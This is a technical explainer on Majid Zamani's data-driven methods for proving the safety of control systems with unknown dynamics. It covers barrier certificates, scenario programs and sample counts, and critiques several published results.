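# Majid Zamani on verifying and controlling systems with unknown models from data

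## The problem: proving safety without the system's equations

Software now steers cars, paces hearts and balances power networks, and a single failure can kill. Testing cannot rule out failures in situations nobody tried. Formal verification, a branch of computer science, tries to prove mathematically that a system stays out of dangerous states, usually starting from equations that describe how the system behaves. Majid Zamani, an associate professor of computer science at the University of Colorado Boulder (CU Boulder), works on systems whose equations are unknown. He came to Boulder in 2019 from the Technical University of Munich and has developed a method for such systems with Ali Salamati, Abolfazl Lavaei, Sadegh Soudjani, Amy Nejati and others.

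The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds the work through a CAREER award, a five-year grant for early-career faculty. Award 2145184 runs from June 2022 to May 2027. In its abstract, *CAREER*, Zamani proposes to skip "the model identification phase" and to verify or design control software using only data from a system's behaviour. Each result would come with a confidence figure that improves with more data. Zamani planned to try the algorithms on artificial pancreas systems and on a team of scale-model autonomous vehicles.

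In CU Boulder's 2022 news item *Zamani CAREER award to bridge the gap between industry and academia*, Zamani said that when a researcher asks companies for a model, they reply, "We have the actual car or its simulator", but have no precise mathematical description. A machine may have thousands of components and hundreds of interacting programs, so an accurate model is very hard to build, and Zamani added that a finished one would be too complex to analyse. Companies therefore don't use academic techniques. "There is a gap between their assumptions and ours," Zamani said. In CU Boulder's *New CS faculty Zamani wants to make self-driving cars safer* (2019), Zamani had said that industry relied on field testing, while formal methods could ensure safety "given the appropriate modeling assumptions". The CAREER project aims to reduce the number of assumptions needed.

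These are one researcher's impressions of industry, not backed by figures, and they leave open which data the companies should use. The 2022 news item mentions recordings made while a person drives the car, but the theorems behind the method require many independent samples, each made by starting the system in a randomly chosen state and recording where it goes in one step. Consecutive moments of one drive do not qualify. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Zamani co-wrote, describes methods of this kind as "primarily suited to simulator-based settings", so the companies' simulators are the suitable source of data.

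### With or without a model in between

In the older, indirect approach, engineers estimate the missing equations by fitting a model to the data, then apply existing model-based methods to that model. The direct approach derives the proof from the data without producing a model.

Samari and colleagues acknowledge that the indirect route makes all the classical techniques available once the model is accurate enough. Their main objection is that a proof about the fitted model carries over to the real machine only if someone can bound the difference between the two, which is hard to do. Engineers can identify linear systems well, but their tools for nonlinear ones are much weaker, so the indirect route is mostly limited to linear systems and a few special classes. It also requires two stages of work, when practitioners often prefer one.

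Zamani has also worked on this route. The abstract of Zamani's NSF project *CPS*, which ran from 2021 to 2024, describes a plan to learn a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, and then use it to compute safety certificates. A 2020 method by Jagtap and colleagues, which Samari and colleagues review, follows the same two steps. Their method treats only part of the dynamics as unknown, because it requires knowing beforehand how the control input enters the equations.

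The direct route is also difficult, because a finite data set never contains every behaviour. One must show that a conclusion drawn from the observed states also holds at the unobserved ones. This requires restarting the system many times, and the number of restarts rises steeply with the number of state variables.

Several of the survey's authors build direct methods themselves, and the contrast is probably less sharp than the two labels suggest. Methods based on Gaussian processes also produce guarantees, with probabilities that reflect the model's remaining uncertainty. The direct method still requires prior knowledge of a limit on how abruptly the unknown dynamics can change.

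### The safety question

The *state* of a system is the list of n numbers that describes it at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. The state set X contains all the states under consideration. At each time step the system moves to a next state f(x, w), which depends on the current state x and a random disturbance w. A *trajectory* is the resulting sequence of states. The engineer chooses an *initial set*, where trajectories may begin, an *unsafe set*, which they must not enter, and a *horizon* of H steps. The system is safe if no trajectory from the initial set reaches the unsafe set within the horizon.

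That demand is usually too strict for systems with random disturbances, because a long enough run of unfavorable disturbances could push almost any system into an unsafe state. In *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021) therefore seek a lower bound, 1 − ρ, on the probability that a trajectory stays safe. They assume that both f and the distribution of w are unknown, and they use only a set of pairs, each containing a state and an observed next state.

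The exact probability is hard to compute even when f and the noise are known. In principle, one computes it backwards in time. Let v_t(x) be the chance that a system in state x at time t is in the unsafe set then or at some later step up to H. At time H, v_H is 1 on the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere. At earlier times, v_t is still 1 on the unsafe set, and at any other state it equals the average of v_{t+1} over the possible next states. But this average has to be computed at uncountably many states. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, call the exact calculation generally intractable, even for simple linear systems with noise.

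### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate avoids the recursion. It is a single function B, never negative, that works as a kind of danger score for states. In the version that Salamati and colleagues use, it has to meet three conditions, for some constants λ > 1 and c ≥ 0:

- B(x) ≤ 1 at every initial state;
- B(x) ≥ λ at every unsafe state;
- the expected value of B at the next state is at most B(x) + c, at every state x.

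Any function that meets them gives the bound

safety probability ≥ 1 − (1 + cH)/λ.

The score B starts at 1 or below and gains at most c per step on average, so it is unlikely to reach λ within H steps. To bound the probability, we compare B with the exact recursion, as Chen, Li and Yin (2025) do for a more general form of the conditions in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*. Working backward from t = H, we show that v_t(x) ≤ (B(x) + c(H − t))/λ at every time t. This holds at t = H because B is at least λ wherever v is 1. If it holds at time t + 1, then it holds at time t for states outside the unsafe set, because averaging over the next states raises B by at most c, which is the extra c that the inequality allows at time t. It also holds at unsafe states, where v is 1 and B/λ is at least 1. At t = 0, B(x) ≤ 1, so the chance of failure is at most (1 + cH)/λ.

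Without noise, the result is much stronger. If B never rises along any trajectory and is higher at every unsafe state than at any initial state, then no trajectory from an initial state ever reaches an unsafe one.

As a small example, let x be a car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane. At each step the steering removes a tenth of the offset, and wind gusts add noise w with mean zero and variance 0.01 (a typical push of 10 centimetres), so the next state is 0.9x + w. The car starts within 1 metre of the centre, an offset of 1.5 metres or more is unsafe, and the horizon is 10 steps. Take B(x) = x².

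On the initial set x² is at most 1, as the first condition requires. On the unsafe set it is at least 1.5² = 2.25, so λ = 2.25. The expected value of B at the next state is 0.81x² + 0.01, which never exceeds x² + 0.01, so c = 0.01. The bound is 1 − (1 + 0.01 × 10)/2.25, or about 0.51.

### Why the bound can be far too low

The car's actual probability of keeping to its lane is far higher than 0.51, which would be too low to be useful. If the gusts follow a normal distribution, the chances of being 1.5 metres off centre at each of the ten steps add up to less than three in a million, even for a car that starts a metre off centre.

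Part of the gap comes from c, the largest average rise of B at any state, which is counted at every step. In the example, this largest rise occurs at x = 0, in the middle of the lane, where the car is safest. At x = 1, the expected value of B falls from 1 to 0.82. Because c accumulates, the bound reaches zero at a horizon of 125 steps, although the real danger has hardly changed. Another part of the gap comes from using only the average of B. The same 0.51 must hold for every noise distribution with mean zero and variance 0.01, including ones with rare, violent gusts.

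The bound depends heavily on the choice of B. With normally distributed noise, B(x) = x⁴ gives λ ≈ 5.06 and c ≈ 0.002, and the bound for the same car rises to about 0.80. Laurenti and Lahijanian give a more extreme example, a random walk with steps of standard deviation 0.1 that starts within 0.25 of zero and has to stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps. A fourth-degree polynomial certifies a safety probability of 0.8275. The function that is 1 on the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere certifies nothing, even though it matches the exact recursion at the final step. At the edge of the safe region, the chance of leaving in one step is about one half, and the bound counts that chance for each of the ten steps, so the total is about 5, too large to limit the probability of leaving.

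Sharper formulas recover some of the loss. Samari and colleagues list one for cases where B shrinks on average by a fixed factor, apart from the constant c. For the car with B(x) = x², that factor is 0.81, and the bound rises only from 0.51 to 0.53. Chen and colleagues attribute some of the remaining slack to a restriction that the standard conditions need only because of the unsafe states, and they propose looser conditions without it. The main alternative to certificates is to divide the state set into finitely many cells and compute probabilities on them. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that this method, unlike the usual barrier method, converges to the exact answer as the cells shrink, but the computation grows with the number of cells.

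A failed search for a certificate does not show that the system is unsafe. The conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary, and the search covers only functions of one chosen form, called the template. For example, a search using quadratics could not certify that the car stays safe with probability at least 0.9. The minimum of any quadratic on the unsafe set is at most 2.25 times its maximum on the initial set, so the bound could not exceed 0.56 even with c = 0. The search would fail even though the car's probability of becoming unsafe is at most three in a million.

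### What data can and cannot replace

Only the third condition contains the unknown dynamics. The other two involve B and the engineer's chosen sets, so anyone can check them without a model. For the third, engineers can use data to estimate the expected next value of B at each sampled state. An optimization program can then choose the coefficients of B so that the condition holds at every sample by a margin.

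Drawing any conclusion about the states between the samples requires a *Lipschitz constant*. A function g has Lipschitz constant L if |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y, where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two states. This means g is nowhere steeper than L. In the car example, with c = 0.01, the left side of the third condition minus the right side is −0.19x². For offsets up to 2 metres, this function has Lipschitz constant 0.76. At a sample x = 1, the condition holds with 0.19 to spare. Since 0.19/0.76 = 0.25, it must also hold for every offset within 25 centimetres of that sample. If there are enough samples, and the condition holds with enough to spare at each, the regions around them can cover the whole state set.

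The method still needs some knowledge of the dynamics to set the constant L. For quadratic certificates and noise that is added to the next state, Salamati and colleagues compute an upper limit on L from limits on the size of the unknown function and of its derivatives. An engineer must be able to vouch for those limits. They also describe estimating L from data by fitting a statistical distribution to the steepest slopes observed between pairs of samples. This option is weaker, because the steepest stretch may lie where there are no samples, and the fitted distribution can only extrapolate to it.

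Using data introduces a second source of chance. The *safety probability* concerns the system's own noise, such as the gusts of wind in the example, which would be there even if the equations were known. The *confidence* concerns randomness in the data, which depends on which states were sampled and which disturbances occurred during recording. A complete guarantee has the form "with confidence at least 1 − β, the safety probability is at least 1 − ρ."

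Salamati and colleagues define confidence by imagining the whole procedure repeated with fresh data each time, and they require that it give a wrong bound in at most a fraction β of the runs. Suppose a hundred teams test the same car, each with its own data, at a confidence of 99% and a required safety probability of 0.95. On average, at most one team will wrongly certify the car, and that team will have no way of telling. Some teams may obtain no certificate, which does not count as an error. Even if a certificate is right, up to one trip in twenty may end outside the lane, because wind will still disturb the car however much data the team collects. CU Boulder's report that more data would bring higher confidence refers only to confidence in this sense, not to the probability of safety.

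## Verifying safety from samples, step by step

Zamani's group first developed the method for systems without random disturbances. *Formal safety verification of unknown continuous-time systems* (Lavaei, Nejati and colleagues, 2021) presented it for systems that change continuously in time. *Formal Verification of Unknown Discrete- and Continuous-Time Systems* (Nejati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2023) added systems that change in discrete steps, and applied the method to room temperature, a jet engine compressor and a DC motor. Salamati and colleagues extended it to systems with random disturbances.

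### Systems without noise

Without noise, each state x has only one possible next state f(x), so a single observation gives f(x) exactly. The engineer first chooses a template for the barrier certificate, such as B(x) = b₀ + b₁x + b₂x² for a single state variable, and leaves the coefficients undetermined. The three barrier conditions are the same as before, except that c now limits the actual rise of B in each step, not the average rise. So if 1 + cH is less than λ, the system is certain to stay safe over the horizon.

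Each condition has the form "some expression is at most zero". The third, for example, is B(f(x)) − B(x) − c ≤ 0. Replacing the zeros with a shared variable K, and making K as small as possible, gives the *robust convex program* (RCP):

minimize K, subject to h(x, d) ≤ K at every state x in X.

Here d stands for the decision variables other than K (the coefficients of B, λ and c), and h(x, d) is the largest of the expressions at x. If the minimum is zero or less, some choice of d meets all the conditions. The further K lies below zero, the larger the margin by which they are met.

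Nobody can solve the RCP directly, because f is unknown and X contains infinitely many states. The *scenario convex program* (SCP) imposes the constraints only at N independently sampled states and replaces f with the observed next states. A polynomial B is linear in its coefficients, so the constraints are linear too, and standard solvers can handle millions of them.

The optimal value K* of the SCP may be negative even though a condition fails somewhere between the samples. A final check, the *margin condition*, rules this out:

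K* + L·G⁻¹(ε) ≤ 0.

L is a Lipschitz constant of h, and G⁻¹(ε) is a distance that shrinks as N grows. If the inequality holds, the conditions hold at every state in X with confidence 1 − β, which the engineer chooses beforehand.

### Why the margin condition works

A state is *failing* if h is greater than K* there. No sampled state is failing, because the SCP imposed the constraint at each of them. If the failing states had a large total probability under the sampling distribution, the samples would probably have included some of them. Scenario theory, which studies optimization with sampled constraints, shows that with confidence 1 − β, the failing states have a total probability of at most ε. For a program with m decision variables, ε is the value at which a set of probability ε has probability β of containing fewer than m of the N samples.

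The function G gives a lower bound on how probable the sampling makes each part of X: every ball of radius r around a state in X has probability at least G(r). If G(r) is greater than ε, such a ball is too probable to contain only failing states, so each failing state has a passing one within about G⁻¹(ε). At the passing state h is at most K*, and over that distance it can rise by at most L·G⁻¹(ε). So h is at most K* + L·G⁻¹(ε) everywhere, and the margin condition requires this sum to be zero or less.

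In the previous section's car example, now without wind, the offset x becomes 0.9x at each step, X runs from −2 to 2 metres, and the horizon is 10 steps. If the engineer fixes B(x) = x² and c = 0.1, B is at least 2.25 on the unsafe set. This exceeds 1 + cH = 2, so only the condition on the dynamics remains to be checked. Its left side is −0.19x² − 0.1, which gives K* ≤ −0.1 and L = 0.76. The check passes if G⁻¹(ε) is at most 0.1/0.76, or about 13 centimetres. A state at the edge of X has neighbours on only one side, so ε is 13 centimetres divided by the 4-metre width of X, or about 0.033. K is the only variable left, and the chance that all N samples miss a set of that probability is 0.967^N, which falls below 1% at about 138 samples.

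The example would not work with c = 0. A car in the exact centre of the lane stays there, so B does not fall, and K* would be too close to zero for the check to pass. Any system that stays within X has the same problem at the state where B is lowest, because the next state cannot have a lower value. The margin must therefore come from c, but c uses up part of the gap between 1 and λ at every step, which limits the horizon.

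L also depends on the coefficients of B, which the engineer does not know before solving. For quadratic certificates, Salamati and colleagues add a limit on the size of the coefficients to the program and raise it step by step if they find no solution. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, do not use Lipschitz constants, but they assume that the equations are known and only the noise distribution is unknown.

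### Adding noise

With noise, the third condition concerns the expected value of B at the next state, which a single observation cannot reveal. Salamati and colleagues restart the system N̂ times from each sampled state and average B over the N̂ successors. Because the average may be too low by chance, they add an allowance δ to it. The SCP then minimizes K under five constraints:

- −B(x) ≤ K at every sampled state;
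- B(x) − 1 ≤ K at every sampled initial state;
- λ − B(x) ≤ K at every sampled unsafe state;
- (1 + cH)/ρ − λ ≤ K;
- (average of B over the N̂ successors of x) − B(x) − c + δ ≤ K at every sampled state.

The fourth condition enforces the required safety probability by ensuring that (1 + cH)/λ is at most ρ when K is at most zero. The first two limit how far below zero K can be, because they require B to lie between −K and 1 + K at an initial state, which is impossible if K is below −0.5. The check can therefore pass only if L·G⁻¹(ε) is at most one half, whatever the system.

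The whole procedure has six steps.

1. Choose the template, the horizon H, the permitted failure probability ρ and the confidence parameters β and β_s.
2. Choose δ, and find an upper bound M̂ on the variance of B at the next state. Set N̂ ≥ M̂/(δ²β_s).
3. Draw N independent states and observe N̂ successors of each.
4. Solve the SCP for K*.
5. Compute ε from N, β and the number of decision variables, and then the distance G⁻¹(ε).
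6. If K* + L·G⁻¹(ε) ≤ 0, conclude with confidence at least 1 − 3β − β_s that the safety probability over H steps is at least 1 − ρ.

The formula for N̂ comes from Chebyshev's inequality. An average of N̂ independent values has variance at most M̂/N̂, so the chance of an error larger than δ is at most M̂/(N̂δ²). Setting this bound equal to β_s gives the formula. Finding M̂ also requires prior knowledge, such as bounds on the unknown function and on the moments of the noise.

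The factor 3 appears because some constraints apply only on the initial or the unsafe set. h can jump at the edges of these sets, so no Lipschitz constant covers all of X. Salamati and colleagues therefore count β once for each of three regions. An earlier conference paper by Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues, *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021), counted β only once.

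### Three rooms

The main worked example of Salamati and colleagues has three adjoining rooms that exchange heat with each other and with outside air at 10 °C. The state is the three room temperatures, each between 17 and 30 °C. All rooms start between 17 and 18 °C, and temperatures of 29 °C or more are unsafe. The horizon is three steps of five minutes each. The data come from known equations with a little Gaussian noise, but the procedure treats the equations as unknown.

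A quadratic in three variables has 10 coefficients. With λ, c and K, that makes 13 decision variables. The required safety probability is 0.80, so ρ = 0.2.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| β and β_s | 0.005/3 and 0.005 |
| δ and M̂ | 0.05 and 0.005 |
| N̂ = M̂/(δ²β_s) | 400 successors per state |
| N | 6 million states |
| ε | 4.36 × 10⁻⁶ |
| G⁻¹(ε) = 16.09 × ε^(1/3) | about 0.263 °C |
| L | 1.5 |
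| K* | −0.46 |
| K* + L·G⁻¹(ε) | −0.066 |

The sum is negative, so the check passes. With 99% confidence, the probability that the rooms stay out of the unsafe range for 15 minutes is at least 0.80. When Salamati and colleagues searched for a certificate using the known equations, they obtained 0.875.

The data set contains 6 million × 400 = 2.4 billion observed transitions. Solving the program took about five minutes on a desktop computer. Collecting the data in a real building, at five minutes per transition, would take about 23,000 years, so the method needs a simulator here.

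Much of the lost precision comes from c, which is 0.627 in the solution. The published coefficients and the room equations imply that the expected value of B never rises by more than about 0.11 in one step. The remaining 0.51 is the margin (0.46) plus the allowance δ (0.05). Because c enters the bound once for every step, the bound from this certificate would reach zero within two hours.

The rooms are also an easy case. The equations contain no heater, so rooms that start at 18 °C or below only cool down, and their real chance of reaching 29 °C in 15 minutes is practically zero. Salamati and colleagues describe the goal as staying between 17 and 29 °C, but three rooms at 17 °C cool to about 16.7 °C in the first step. This takes them out of the state set X, which the theorem assumes the system never leaves. The example therefore covers only overheating, and a rigorous version would need a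 state set that includes lower temperatures.

The value L = 1.5 is also a problem. Salamati and colleagues' theorem requires an L that covers all the sampled constraints, but they estimated it from data with a procedure that they illustrate on the constraint containing the dynamics. The published certificate is steeper than 1.5, changing by up to 4.7 per degree when all rooms are near 30 °C. With L = 4.7, the sum would be about +0.78 and the check would fail.

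This can be fixed without more data, because the constraints that don't involve the dynamics need no sampling. Direct evaluation shows that the published quadratic is positive throughout X, below 0.6 on the initial set, and above 15 wherever a room has reached 29 °C, so λ = 14.87 lies between the last two bounds. For the constraint that does involve the dynamics, the room equations give a slope of at most about 0.7, so 1.5 is large enough.

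The second example is a model of a BMW 320i moving at 5 metres per second. With 6 million states and 3,000 successors for each, K* is −0.4518 and the final sum is −0.01. The resulting safety probability is at least 0.80 over 0.3 seconds, with 90% confidence. The car starts at least 5.5 metres from the unsafe area and covers only about 1.5 metres in that time, so this case is also easy.

### When the check fails

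The SCP has a solution even if the system is unsafe. For example, with ρ = 0.2, every constraint holds at K = 3 if all coefficients of B are zero, λ = 2, c = 0 and δ ≤ 3. The solver therefore always returns a solution, and the engineer has to check the sign of the final sum.

A positive sum, like any failed search for a certificate, does not show whether the system is safe. The template may be too simple, the samples too few, the bound L too loose or the required probability too high. Samari and colleagues point out that the margin condition can be checked only after the SCP has been solved. The engineer therefore chooses the confidence beforehand without knowing whether the data will yield a certificate.

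Retrying with new data after a failure is legitimate, but it lowers the overall confidence. Each attempt has a chance of producing a wrong certificate, and these chances can add up. An engineer who plans up to five attempts at 99% confidence each can claim only 95% for the series.

### A gap in the averaging step

The proof that N̂ successors per state are enough is incomplete. Chebyshev's inequality, as Salamati and colleagues apply it, limits the error of one average, at one state, for a function B fixed before sampling. The SCP requires all N averages to be accurate at once. With β_s = 0.005 and 6 million states, the inequality would allow errors larger than δ at 30,000 states on average. The solver also chooses B after sampling, and minimizing K favours coefficients for which the averages happen to be too low. The journal version repeats the preprint's proof, and the earlier conference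 paper gives the same formula for N̂ without a proof.

The standard remedy for the first problem is a union bound, which divides the permitted error β_s among the N states. The requirement becomes N̂ ≥ N·M̂/(δ²β_s), so the three-room example would need 2.4 billion successors per state instead of 400, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ transitions in total. This calculation is not in any of the three papers. For the second problem, the engineer could observe new successors from the same states and recompute K for the certificate already found, since that certificate does not depend on the new data.

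The repair needs far fewer samples if more is known about the noise. Suppose that, from any given state, the noise can vary the next value of B only within a range of width 1. Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to bounded quantities, then requires N̂ ≥ ln(N/β_s)/(2δ²). That is about 4,200 successors per state, or 25 billion transitions in total.

The gap probably does not matter in the three-room example. An average of 400 values there has a standard deviation of at most 0.0035, so δ is about 14 standard deviations, and Gaussian noise practically never produces errors that large. But the theorem is meant for noise of unknown distribution, which may include rare, large disturbances. The published proof does not establish the stated confidence for such systems.

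A smaller error affects an extension that lets the expected value of B at the next state be as high as κB(x) + c, with κ between 0 and 1. The program is non-convex because κ multiplies the unknown coefficients, so Salamati and colleagues try a finite list of M values for κ. A sum in their proof implies that covering all M candidates requires replacing β with β/M in the formula for ε, but the printed theorem has Mβ. The printed version would make the check easier to pass as the engineer tries more candidates. With ten candidates and the numbers from the three-room example, the correction increases G⁻¹(ε) by only about 5%.

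## How many samples are needed and what the confidence covers

The three-room run used 6 million sampled states. The number of samples needed depends mostly on which guarantee the engineer wants, and Samari and colleagues describe three options.

### Three guarantees for one problem

The plain *scenario guarantee* does without the margin condition. The engineer solves the SCP, checks that K* is at most zero, and accepts that the barrier conditions may fail at some unsampled states. The share of such states, under the sampling distribution, is the *violation probability* ν. With confidence 1 − β it stays below a chosen ν if

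N ≥ (2/ν)(ln(1/β) + number of decision variables).

The formula contains no Lipschitz constant. Raising the confidence requires few extra samples because N depends on β only through a logarithm. But N grows in proportion to 1/ν, so no finite number of samples brings ν to zero.

Combining random samples with a Lipschitz constant L, as in the three-room run, rules out all violations. This guarantee holds only with a certain confidence, because the random draw could leave a large gap between samples.

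In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Safety Controllers via Multiple Control Barrier Certificates*, Nejati and Zamani (2023) remove that chance too by placing the samples on a grid, so that every state in X lies within a distance r of a sample. If K* + L·r ≤ 0, the conditions hold everywhere. This argument involves no randomness when the system has no noise, so the confidence is 1.

| Guarantee | Samples for the three rooms | States where a condition may fail | Confidence |
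|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, ν = 1% | about 3,880 | up to 1% | 99.8% |
| Random samples and L | 6 million | none | 99.5% |
| Grid and L | about 51,000 | none | 100% |

Only the 6 million figure comes from a published run. The other two are calculated from the formulas for the same problem, with 13 variables, β = 0.005/3 and a state set of side 13. The grid figure also assumes that K* stays at −0.46 and L at 1.5. Under those assumptions, r can be 0.307 °C, which requires 37 points along each side. All three rows leave out the repeated restarts that average out the noise.

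The grid needs far fewer points because random samples cluster. With 6 million random samples, a ball of radius 0.263 °C (the distance in the published check) in the middle of X contains about 200 on average, whereas a grid would need only one or two there. Nejati and Zamani use a simpler count, the volume of X divided by rⁿ, which gives about 76,000 here. In five or more dimensions, that count is too low for a cubic grid because the corners of each cell are more than r from its centre.

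### Why 1% of states is not 1% of accidents

In the scenario guarantee, ν measures a share of states, but safety depends on the whole trajectory. The barrier argument works only if the conditions hold at every state the trajectory visits.

In the lane example X is 4 metres wide, so a strip 4 centimetres wide is 1% of it. Suppose a software fault throws the car out of its lane whenever it comes within 2 centimetres of the centre. The steering removes a tenth of the offset at each step, so every car that starts within a metre of the centre reaches the strip in at most 38 steps. Every such trip ends in an accident, although the condition fails at only 1% of states. If the failing states instead lie where no trajectory goes, they cause no accidents. So ν alone does not bound the probability of an accident.

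*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) applies scenario sampling to neural networks that serve as certificates for high-dimensional systems, and has the same caveat. Its bound on the probability of success holds only if the conditions are also true on the small set that the samples may have missed.

### Growth with dimension

Ruling out violations takes the most samples when the state has many variables. With n variables, halving the distance between samples takes 2ⁿ times as many, whether they are random or on a grid. For three rooms with one variable each, that is 8 times as many, and for six it is 64.

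Adding variables enlarges the grid even more. With the same side length, K* and L, a grid for six rooms would have about 20 billion points instead of 51,000. The scenario guarantee at ν = 1% would need only about 7,500 samples, up from 3,880, because the dimension affects its sample count just through the number of template coefficients.

Nejati and Zamani write that, to their knowledge, almost all data-driven methods with a 100% guarantee have this exponential growth. Outside researchers Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) also encountered it in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* when they applied the earlier random-sampling method of Nejati and colleagues to a system with four state variables. Even 10¹⁹ samples guaranteed a confidence of only 10⁻³⁰, which is too low to be useful.

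### What the stated confidence leaves out

The confidence figure covers only the risk of drawing unrepresentative samples. It is calculated as if the Lipschitz constant L were known, even when engineers estimate L from the steepest slopes in the data. Nejati and Zamani record the steepest slope in each of many batches of pairs of nearby points, then fit a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for the largest values in a sample, to these maxima. They use the upper end of the fitted distribution as their estimate of L.

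The estimate of L converges to the true value only as the pairs get arbitrarily close and their number goes to infinity. For a finite data set there is no bound on the error, and an L that is too low can make an invalid certificate pass. In their jet engine example, K* is −0.0126, r is 0.01 and the estimate of L is 0.93. The check fails for any L above 1.26, so the "100% correctness guarantee" depends on the estimate being no more than about a quarter below the true value.

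Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, prove how fast an estimate of this kind improves for systems with noise. With N data points and n state variables, the error shrinks like N^(−1/(3+n)). With three state variables, halving the error therefore takes 64 times as much data. This result also describes only how the error shrinks as N grows large, and does not give its size for a particular data set.

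The formulas for random sampling also require the samples to be independent. A car that stays in the middle of its lane all day produces thousands of states but no information about the edges. A grid does not require independence, but someone has to start the system at every grid point, so in practice the grid method also needs a simulator.

The proof then covers the simulator, so Samari and colleagues' objection to fitted models seems to apply just as strongly to it, unless the simulator itself is the product being tested.

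Finally, each sample is a pair of complete states, but sensors often measure only part of the state. For example, the sensor in an artificial pancreas measures only glucose, but the insulin still active in the body also affects what happens next.

### Fewer samples from the same theory

Zamani's group has tried to reduce the number of samples while keeping the margin condition. The usual formula for ε assumes the worst case, in which the solution is determined by as many samples as there are decision variables. In the *wait-and-judge* method of 2022, Salamati and colleagues first solve the SCP and then count the *support constraints*, the sampled constraints whose removal would change the optimum. A lower count gives a smaller ε.

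Their example is a pair of connected water tanks with levels between 1 and 10 metres. They report needing 70,000 sampled states instead of 1,337,297 for the same 99% confidence, and less than 30 seconds of computation instead of two hours.

The numbers do not support this saving. For the run with 70,000 states, Salamati and colleagues used an upper limit of 10 instead of counting the support constraints, so they did not get the method's advantage. They give ε as 0.67 × 10⁻⁴. But if ten samples out of 70,000 determine the solution, a new state violates it with an average probability of about 10/70,000, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, and a bound that holds with 99% confidence must be higher than that average. Solving their equation gives about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴. With that value, the final sum is about +0.10 instead of −0.017, so the check fails. Passing it would take about 270,000 states if K* stayed the same.

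Both the old and the new figure also omit a factor for the size of the state set. This factor was 16.09 in the three-room example and would be about 10 for uniformly sampled tanks. In two dimensions, including a factor of 10 multiplies the number of samples by about a hundred.

In *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems*, Salamati and Zamani separate finding a certificate from testing it. Their *repetitive* method solves the SCP with 70,000 states and tests the result on 1,017,100 new ones. If too many of the new states violate the constraints, it starts again with fresh data. For the same tanks, the method succeeded in the fifth round, after 22 seconds of computing. They compare their 70,000 states with the earlier 1,337,297, but the five rounds together used about 5.4 million, so the method saves computing time but not data. Its final check uses the same distance formula without the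 size factor.

Aminzadeh, Ashoori and colleagues (2024), in *A Physics-Informed Scenario Approach with Data Mitigation for Safety Verification*, use a rough physical model to filter the data, keeping only samples where the model's prediction is close to the observed next state. This reduced 220,000 samples to 109,971 for a model of market prices, and 810,000 to 407,911 for a jet engine. They had to collect all the data first to make the comparison, and they acknowledge that the number of samples still grows exponentially with dimension.

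A coarser grid would have saved far more. With all 810,000 jet engine samples, K* was −0.0229 and L was 0.2733, so r could have been as large as 0.084. The state set is a square of side 0.9, and an 8 by 8 grid puts every point in it within that distance of a sample. If K* and L stayed about the same, 64 samples would have been enough.

### Using the structure of the system

Knowing something about how the system is built saves more samples. In 2021, Noroozi, Salamati and Zamani split a network of many similar parts into subsystems. Each subsystem gets its own certificate, which treats the states of neighbouring subsystems as outside inputs. If the subsystems affect one another weakly enough, the certificates combine into one for the whole network.

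For six rooms in a ring, each exchanging heat with two neighbours, every subsystem involves three temperatures. Six grids of 51,000 points each have about 300,000 points in total, compared with 20 billion for the undivided problem. This is a rough illustration, because it assumes the same K* and L for every subsystem, and the condition on the coupling would use up some of the margin. Strongly coupled systems may fail that condition even if they are safe.

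Other methods need only one recorded run, provided the engineer knows the general form of the equations. In a linear system, for example, the next state is Ax + Bu, where x is the current state, u is the control input, and the matrices A and B are unknown. If the recorded pairs of state and input are varied enough, any new pair is a weighted sum of recorded ones, and its next state is the same weighted sum of the recorded next states. This takes at least n + m transitions for a system with n state variables and m inputs. With three state variables and one input, four transitions could be enough if the measurements are exact.

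The recording of a drive, which is useless for the scenario theorems, is the right kind of data here. But the same condition on the data would also let an engineer solve for A and B, so direct and indirect methods differ little in this case.

*Data-Efficient Control of Polynomial Systems via Physics-Guided Quadratic Constraints* (Ashoori, Aminzadeh and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to polynomial equations with bounded disturbances. The engineer supplies a list of terms that includes every term in the true equations. If physics also gives approximate coefficients, with limits on their error, a shorter recording is enough. Ashoori and colleagues criticize scenario methods for requiring many independent trajectories, but acknowledge that they handle a much wider range of nonlinear systems.

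### Rivals that sample whole trajectories

Rickard and colleagues instead treat a whole trajectory as one sample, drawing only its starting state at random. They train a neural network as the certificate until the barrier conditions hold along the recorded trajectories. The algorithm also keeps track of a small subset of the trajectories that would have produced the same network on its own. The size of this subset and the total number of trajectories determine the bound on the risk that the certificate fails on a new trajectory. The bound does not depend directly on the dimension of the state or the size of the network. Here a bound of 1% does mean that at most 1% of trajectories end in an accident, provided their starting states are drawn in the same way.

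They compared the two approaches on a DC motor with two state variables, at 99% confidence. The method of Nejati and colleagues took 257,149 samples and about 12 minutes. Their own method took 1,000 samples and about a second, and gave a risk of at most 1%. For a system with eight state variables, 1,000 trajectories gave a risk of at most 1.9%.

Rickard and colleagues criticize the older method for scaling exponentially with dimension and for requiring Lipschitz constants and knowledge of the sampling distribution. The last requirement seems the least serious, since an engineer with a simulator chooses that distribution. They also acknowledge that the older guarantee is stronger, because it covers every trajectory. Comparing sample counts somewhat favors their method, since each of their samples is a whole trajectory, while each of the older method's 257,149 samples is a single step.

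*Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) gives the same type of bound for systems that change continuously in time.

An engineer who accepts some risk may not need a certificate. Rickard and colleagues also directly checked whether each of 1,000 sampled trajectories was safe. On their main safety example, this bounded the risk at 1.1% in six seconds, while the neural certificate took about two hours and gave a bound of 4.4%. They value the certificate mainly as a step towards designing controllers.

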